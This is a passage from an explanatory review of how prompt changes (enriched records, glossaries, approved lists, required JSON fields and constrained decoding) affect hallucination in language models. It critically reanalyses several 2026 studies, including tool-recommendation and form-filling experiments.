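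The record could also become part of a knowledge graph, written as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, but this reformatting can lose information. The triples (patient, takes, doxycycline) and (doxycycline, has dose, 100 mg) attach the dose to the drug instead of the prescription. If a second patient takes 200 mg, the graph contains two doses of doxycycline and no longer shows who takes which. Making each prescription its own entity, linked to a patient, a drug and a dose, avoids the problem.

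Many comparisons change the form and the content at once. In the insurance study described in the previous section, the knowledge graph added definitions to the data. The study had no condition that supplied the same definitions as ordinary text, so it's unclear how much of GPT-4's gain came from the graph form.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether labelled fields make summaries of medical notes more faithful, and is also considering adding a line on each drug's purpose. Separating the effects of these two changes requires four versions of the prompt. The error rates below are invented, and each is the share of summaries that contain an error.

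| | Purpose not stated | Purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Prose** | 12% | 5% |
| **Labelled fields** | 11% | 4% |

A developer who compared only the original prose with the enriched fields would see errors fall from 12% to 4% and might credit the format. In this example, the added information accounts for 7 of the 8 percentage points and the format for 1, so adding that information to the prose in one more sentence would have achieved nearly the same result.

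## What happens when these changes are compared or combined?

A working system often makes several of these changes at once. It may split the task, define its terms, supply records and require the answer in a fixed format.

Two studies from 2026 come closest to showing what each change contributes. Freeman and colleagues, whose ventilation glossary was discussed earlier, compared five methods on industrial tasks but did not combine them. Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, switched three changes on and off in a system that recommends engineering software.

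### Five methods for industrial tasks

Freeman and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-chat throughout. For each method, the model wrote one answer from an ordinary prompt and another with the method, then judged whether the second was better, the same or worse. The researchers ran each method 100 times, always on the same prompt.

For repeated sampling, the model wrote a project plan for a system that collects and stores sensor data. A program sent the same request up to five times and stopped early if the model rated two successive answers at least 0.85 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. The program kept the last answer and used the first as the baseline.

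The extract-then-write method split the same task into two calls. The first listed the facts and requirements in the request, and the second wrote the plan from that list.

The single-task agents dealt with a failure of a company's business software that had six simultaneous symptoms, such as a server that had run out of memory. In the baseline, one call had to find the cause, rank the affected components, plan the repair and write a report. The single-task method split these jobs among four calls, and each later call also received the earlier results.

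In the test of enriched records, the model had to explain why a cooling system was blowing warm air. The baseline prompt contained sensor records with little more than a name and a state for each component. The enriched records added each component's exact type, normal range, fault value and units, along with the parts it depends on and the usual consequence of a fault.

In the glossary injection test, the model diagnosed a ventilation fault from a report that contained 17 abbreviations by the paper's count, including the ambiguous "DX". The baseline prompt had no glossary.

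After the 100 runs, Freeman and colleagues revised four of the methods and tried each revision 10 times.

| Method | Better | Same | Worse | Revision | Better, of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched records | 100 | 0 | 0 | None | 10 |
| Single-task agents | 80 | 19 | 1 | A fifth call reconciles the four results | 10 |
| Glossary | 77 | 22 | 1 | A separate call first selects the relevant terms | 6 |
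| Repeated sampling | 75 | 18 | 7 | The model names three flaws in its draft and corrects them | 10 |
| Extract, then write | 34 | 25 | 41 | The second call also gets the original request | 8 |

### Why extracting the facts made the plans worse

Extract-then-write was the only method that did more harm than good. Freeman and colleagues attribute this to the handover between the two calls, because the second call received only the extracted list, like the call that wrote the medical letter in an earlier example. The finished plans were well organised but often lacked monitoring, documentation, security work and automated software testing and release.

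In the revised version, the second call received the original request as a checklist, and 8 of 10 plans beat the baseline. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 49% to 94%. Even the low end is above 34%, so the improvement is probably real.

Its cause is less certain, because the prompts printed in the paper's appendix don't match the explanation. Monitoring, documentation and automated releases don't appear in the printed request, so the extraction step can't have lost them as stated requirements. The baseline plans apparently included them as good practice. The printed prompt for the first version also contains the original request, although according to the paper's description the second call did not receive it. If the printed prompt is the one that was used, the revision changed little more than the wording.

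A plan without monitoring is incomplete but may contain no false statements, so the 41 "worse" verdicts do not show that extraction made the model invent more.

### What a "better" verdict is worth

The results for repeated sampling cast doubt on the judge. The model generated both of the compared answers independently from the same prompt. When the program stopped after two answers, a fair judge should therefore have preferred the baseline and the "improved" answer equally often. When the program needed more answers, the last one resembled the one before it and may have been more typical of the model, but that hardly explains a score of 75 to 7.

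One likely reason is the judge's prompt, which labels one answer "Control" and the other "Method". Freeman and colleagues randomly swapped the order of the answers, but that doesn't remove a preference for a label. If the label caused most of the 75 verdicts, a method that changes nothing would score about 75, and the 80 for single-task agents and 77 for the glossary would not be evidence of improvement. The difference between 80 and 75 has a 95% interval of about ±12 points. The tasks also differed, so a method that changes nothing may not score 75 on all of them. The researchers could check by giving the judge two baseline answers and labelling one "Method".

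The perfect score for enriched records is harder to dismiss. Freeman and colleagues worry that the judge rewarded longer answers, but the printed prompts asked for three sentences in both conditions, which limits the difference in length. A person also reviewed 20 of the 100 comparisons and agreed that the enriched answers were more useful.

The enriched record for the valve contains the sentence "Jammed closed state causes high superheat and compressor overheating." The question was how the compressor's state related to the valve, so the record nearly states the answer. The bare record contains only the fact that the valve is jammed. Both versions were in JSON, so the added content made the difference, not the format. The result shows that a model can use a diagnosis written into its data, but not how well it would diagnose a fault that the records don't describe.

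Enrichment also uses more tokens. Nine records added about 800, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that a building with more than 200 sensors would need 15,000 to 20,000. For a large enough building, a system would have to select the relevant records and could miss one it needs.

### Does each method remove a different kind of error?

Freeman and colleagues match each method to a different cause of error. The glossary is meant to prevent misread abbreviations, the agents to stop an early mistake from spreading, and the enriched records to replace guesses about what a component does. This explanation is plausible and fits the causes of error described earlier, but the experiment can't confirm it.

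Freeman and colleagues tried each method only on a task chosen to suit it. Testing how the methods work would require trying every method on every task. For example, if a glossary works by preventing misread abbreviations, it should stop the model from diagnosing the wrong component in the ventilation task and leave the project plan, which has few abbreviations, unchanged.

They also did not count hallucinations. The judge combined accuracy, clarity and directness in one verdict, so an answer could win because it was easier to read, even if it kept every false claim. The 100 runs show how much the model varies on one prompt, but they amount to only one case per method as evidence about other outages and faults. The paper acknowledges most of these limits and describes its results as signals from one deployment.

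Some of the prompts may have encouraged the model to invent details. The agent that wrote the outage report had to include a section called "Remediation Applied", although the description of the outage mentions no repairs. The revised form of repeated sampling required the model to name exactly three flaws, even if the draft had only one. In both cases, the model had to give an answer whether or not it had a true one. This problem also appears in the second study.

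### Records, an approved list and a required format

Menxhiqi and Marinova worked with Online-CADCOM, a website that helps engineers choose software for tasks such as designing circuit boards. Its database contains 82 approved programs, and the researchers counted any other program that a model named as a hallucination. They tested three changes:

- *Records* placed 2,000 to 7,000 tokens of database entries in the prompt, with the features of relevant programs and their connections to others.
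- *An approved list* gave the names of all 82 programs and told the model to recommend nothing else.
- *Required JSON* made the model answer in a fixed set of labelled fields, including one for a program's name and one for its ID.

The experiment used 6,912 calls to two generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an older one from January 2026 and a newer one from February. Each model answered 48 questions three times under each condition. The table shows the newer models' hallucination rate, which is the share of program names in their answers that were hallucinated.

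| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 60.3% | 72.4% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Records | 13.7% | 26.2% | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| Approved list | 2.9% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Required JSON | 85.4% | 82.6% | 77.3% | 81.8% |
| Records and list | 3.6% | 16.3% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| All three | 3.3% | 13.3% | 5.9% | 7.5% |

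With both changes in place, the list accounted for nearly all of the reduction in errors. If the records and the list had acted independently, the records would have left 29% of the errors and the list 12%, and together they would have left about 3.5%, for an error rate of 2.3%. The actual rate with both was 8.1%, almost the same as with the list alone.

The overlap is unsurprising, because the records already ended with the names of all 82 programs. The list repeated those names and mainly added an instruction to use no others. A model still needs that instruction even when it has seen the permitted names. The records may also have helped by showing which approved program suits a task, but this rate doesn't capture that, and the study did not measure whether the recommendations were good.

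Requiring JSON raised the average rate by 15.1 points on its own, but lowered it slightly when added to the records and list. Among the newer models, that reduction was statistically significant only for Claude. A developer might therefore reject JSON or consider it harmless, depending on whether they tested it alone or after adding the other two. The researchers did not test JSON with only the records or only the list, so we can't tell which of the two prevents the increase.

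The older models showed the same pattern, averaging 65.3% with none of the changes, 12.2% with the list, 75.4% with JSON alone and 6.8% with all three. Extra reasoning did not help. With all three changes, the newer models averaged 7.5% without extra reasoning and 7.8% with it.

### What the model could not have known

The high baseline of 66.7% comes from prompts that contained neither the records nor the list, so the models had no information about which 82 programs the website approves. In one example, GPT-5.2 recommended Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro for circuit boards. The study counts all three as hallucinations, although they are real products for that purpose.

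A sensible recommendation of a real product is a faithfulness error only if the prompt forbids unlisted products. The fall from 66.7% to 8.2% therefore shows the effect of telling the model about a rule, not whether it states fewer falsehoods.

Menxhiqi and Marinova looked up the 197 most frequent unlisted names, which made up 76.5% of all unlisted mentions. By number of mentions, 59.3% were real products outside the database, 22.6% were inexact versions of approved names, and 18.0% were labels that named no product, such as "Practical Tips". None of the 197 was an invented product.

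The models may still have invented some names. A made-up name would probably occur only once or twice, which would place it among the roughly 2,700 rarer names, which nobody checked. Also, one researcher did all the sorting. But invention was clearly not the main source of the high rates. With all three changes in place, real products from outside the database made up only 2.9% of the names, and most of the remaining errors were inexact names or empty labels.

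The rate also varied by subject. With all three changes, the newer models' rate was 12.7% for circuit-board design software and 4.3% for power converters, although the database has eight main programs for each. The paper suggests that narrow, well-defined subjects are easier. The difference could also arise because several well-known circuit-board design programs are missing from the list, as the theory of Hu and colleagues predicts that such strong associations sometimes outweigh the prompt. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

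### How many answers contain an error

Users see whole answers, and even a low error rate per name can leave most answers with at least one error. Across all the models with all three changes, 49.5% of answers contained at least one unlisted name, and 17.5% contained a real product from outside the database.

The preprint gives inconsistent ranges for individual models. Its abstract gives the share of answers with an unlisted name as 35% to 63%, but elsewhere the range is 25% to 96%. For the newer models without extra reasoning, the figures run from 32.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 91.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

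The abstract's range looks too narrow. Sonnet 4.6 named an average of 19 programs per answer, and 13.3% of them were unlisted, or about 2.5 per answer. If the errors were independent, 93% of its answers would contain at least one unlisted program, close to the reported 91.7%. Gemini named only 8 programs per answer, of which 5.9% were unlisted, and the same calculation gives 38%. The number of recommendations affects the share of answers with an unlisted program as much as their accuracy does, so asking for three programs instead of "suitable programs" might well help more than adding another constraint.

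A program could also delete or flag the remaining unlisted names before the user sees them, using the same database comparison the researchers used to measure the error rate. The researchers preferred to prevent the errors by changing the prompt, because a filter may force the model to answer again. The two approaches can be combined, though, and half the answers still needed filtering even with the changed prompt.

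### Does a required field cause invention?

Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest that JSON on its own has an effect because the format has a required field for a program's name, so the model has to put something in it. Without a list of approved names, the model fills the field with whatever its training has made likely. They call this slot-filling pressure and say the explanation needs testing. If they are right, allowing empty fields should weaken the effect, and adding required fields should strengthen it.

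Part of the rise may come from the counting method. In prose answers, the program searched directly for approved names, but it found other names only if they matched a pattern, such as ending in "Designer", or appeared on a short list of known products. In JSON answers, it could read every name from its field. In a check of 25 answers of each kind, the program had missed 27 names in prose and 1 in JSON.

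By a rough calculation, the missed names could account for up to a third of the 15-point rise. The 50 answers contained 485 detected names, and the JSON answers averaged about 13 each, which leaves about 160 for the prose answers. If all 27 missed names were unlisted, the true baseline would be close to 71%, and the other two-thirds of the rise would still need an explanation. The "Practical Tips" labels fit the idea that a slot gets filled just because it is there, but they are not false claims about a product.

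In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested required fields directly. Thirteen models read about a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but did not see the replies, and had to describe how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in JSON that required a value. The table shows the share of answers that described a reaction. Each figure is based on at least 40 answers.

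| Model | Prose | JSON, empty values allowed | JSON, values required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused the format in 39 of 53 answers) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused every time) |
| Nine small open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 behaved as the slot-filling idea predicts. It almost never invented a reaction when it could say that the evidence was missing, and always invented one when the format didn't let it say so.

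The effect was less clear in the other models. Most of the open models already invented a reaction in prose more than 80% of the time, which left little room for the rate to rise. Sonnet did slightly better in JSON, and Haiku refused to fill in the form. Averaged over all thirteen models, the share of responses with an invented reaction rose from 75% in prose to 85% with required values. Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination, which is true of GPT-5.5 but too general for the rest. The scoring is also strict. It counted any statement about the reaction as invented, although 12,400 likes are some evidence that people approved of the post.

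A second task shows which form fields are prone to invented answers. GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about a customer's telephone call that nobody had transcribed. The form required a choice from a fixed list of moods, with no option for missing information, and in all 20 attempts GPT-5.5 chose a mood, typically "frustrated". It never made up a quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". When the form allowed an "insufficient evidence" answer, GPT-5.5 invented nothing.

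The three Claude models invented nothing about the customer in any format, although Sonnet had described the imaginary replies 90% of the time. A test for one form of hallucination is therefore a poor guide to another. These models now have successors, and the differences between the tested models are too irregular to predict how the newer ones would behave.

### When a format cancels an instruction

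A change that works well in prose can fail when the model has to fill in a required field. Usman added an instruction not to infer people's feelings and to say so if there was no evidence of a reaction. In an earlier version of the prose task, the instruction had cut invented reactions from 39% to 4%. With required JSON fields, it had no effect on four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which still invented a reaction every time. For Microsoft's small Phi-4, invented reactions fell from 100% to 0%, because the model left every required field empty. Each model had only 10 attempts with the instruction, but few more are needed when the results are all or nothing.

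The output format matters when interpreting the evidence on permission to abstain. In the test on reading web pages, telling models to return an empty value for a missing price or author worked well, but the format allowed empty values. If it had required a price, the instruction would have contradicted the format, and some models would probably have followed the format.

When a model refuses to fill in a form, a program that expects JSON may crash if it receives a paragraph of explanation instead. On the customer form, Opus sometimes handled this better by replying in JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A developer can build that reply into the format so that the model has a valid way to report that it can't complete the form.

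### What enforcement adds

A prompt can only request a format. *Constrained decoding* enforces it while the model writes. Before each token, a program works out which tokens the format permits, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For an answer of a single token,

P(answer, enforced) = P(answer) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all permitted answers. Since Z is at most 1, every permitted answer becomes at least as probable as before.

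*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same holds for longer answers, so enforcement cannot make a right answer less likely if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. The proof assumes that the format permits the right answer. Suppose the right description of a customer's mood is "unknown", and a model would write "unknown" with a probability of 0.6, "frustrated" with 0.3 and "calm" with 0.1. If the form has no "unknown" option, Z is 0.4, and the model will write "frustrated" 75% of the time and "calm" 25%.

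Enforcing a format can also produce more wrong answers while it improves accuracy. Suppose that 50% of a model's answers are right, 20% are wrong and 30% are unreadable because they break the format. If enforcement removes the unreadable answers and the rest keep the same ratio of right to wrong, 71% will be right and 29% wrong. A program would have rejected the unreadable answers, but it will accept the extra wrong ones. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports this trade-off in small models. Enforced formats helped when they removed syntax errors without disturbing the task, and hurt when they turned visible failures into correctly formatted but wrong decisions.

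Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that enforcing an output format did not hurt performance compared with using the same prompt and format without enforcement. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the enforced format allowed only four letters. Enforcement raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on this task from 86.8% to 89.9%. Across models and tasks, ruling out impossible answers produced gains of up to 17.4%.

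The prompt seems to cause a loss of accuracy that earlier studies attributed to format enforcement. Qwen3.5-9B scored 77% on puzzles when it had to write its reasoning inside the JSON, compared with 89.9% when it reasoned freely and a second call formatted the answer. Both versions used enforcement, so it can't explain the gap. However, Qwen3-8B did better with its reasoning inside the JSON (78.4% against 72.4%). All of the puzzles had an answer, so the results don't show what happens when the right reply is that the information is missing.

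In that case, permission to abstain may not be enough. Usman tested five small open models with an enforced format that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and they still described the unseen reaction every time. The models were able to use the option, since they sometimes answered "insufficient evidence" about how controversial the post was, but they never did so about people's feelings. Usman suggests that these models avoid the option when using it would leave them without an answer. A simpler explanation is that the models lack caution and a format can't add it. The same models had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers.

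The same reasoning applies to an approved list. If Online-CADCOM enforced its list, the name field could contain only listed programs, and its measured hallucination rate would drop to zero. But when no approved program suited the task, the model would have to recommend an unsuitable one. To prevent this error, which the rate would not show, the list would need an entry such as "no suitable program".

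### Making room for a missing value

How a system handles empty fields also determines whether anyone notices an invented value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, includes rules for required fields that a model can't fill. The model uses the format's default value if there is one. Otherwise, it enters "#" in a text field, which nobody would mistake for data. If the field has fixed options, it enters the first one, which looks exactly like a real reading. For example, if the first option for a customer's mood is "satisfied", the customer will be recorded as satisfied whenever the form is unreadable. Adding "unknown" as an option avoids this.

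Optional fields may also lead a model to leave out facts that are in the source. *ExtractBench* (2026) therefore counts omissions and hallucinations separately. An omission is a field missing from the output when the source has a value for it, and a hallucination is a value in a field that should be empty. A developer who makes fields optional should track both, because a model that answers "unknown" in every field would produce no hallucinations but also no useful information.

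Telling a model that a name doesn't exist can work as well as listing the names that do. *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn* examined agents that call software functions and sometimes make up a function's name. Qwen3 models did so 14 times in 973 trials, but never in 945 trials when the system used a one-line structured reply that listed the valid names. One of the models was also tested with a version of the reply that left out the list, and it made up no names in 253 trials. At the original rate, it would have made up three or four, so this is modest evidence that the list is unnecessary. The Anthropic models tested made up no names even without the structured reply, and they completed slightly fewer tasks with it. The paper recommends the reply only for models that make up names.

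The system described in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) combines most of these measures. It used a model to extract 53 kinds of data from summaries of case reports on sarcoma, a group of cancers. In each call, the model extracted one item from one summary. If the item had fixed options, the prompt listed them all. The model could answer "unknown" for a number or leave a list of options empty, but it had to quote the passage that supported any other answer.

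A program then checked that every option was on the list and that the quotation occurred in the summary. If a check failed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to three attempts in total. Items that never passed went into a log instead of the record, so that a failed extraction did not look like a fact missing from the summary.

These checks can't catch every error. A model could report that a patient survived for 12 months and quote "12 months" from a sentence about how long the treatment lasted. The program would accept the answer because the quotation is real. The description also includes no comparison with simpler versions, so it is unclear whether the separate calls, the fixed options, the permission to answer "unknown" or the quotations contribute most. Removing one measure at a time and counting both invented and omitted values could show this. Testing some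 of the measures in pairs could also help, because the results for JSON in Online-CADCOM suggest that a change that does harm alone may be harmless, or even useful, when combined with another.
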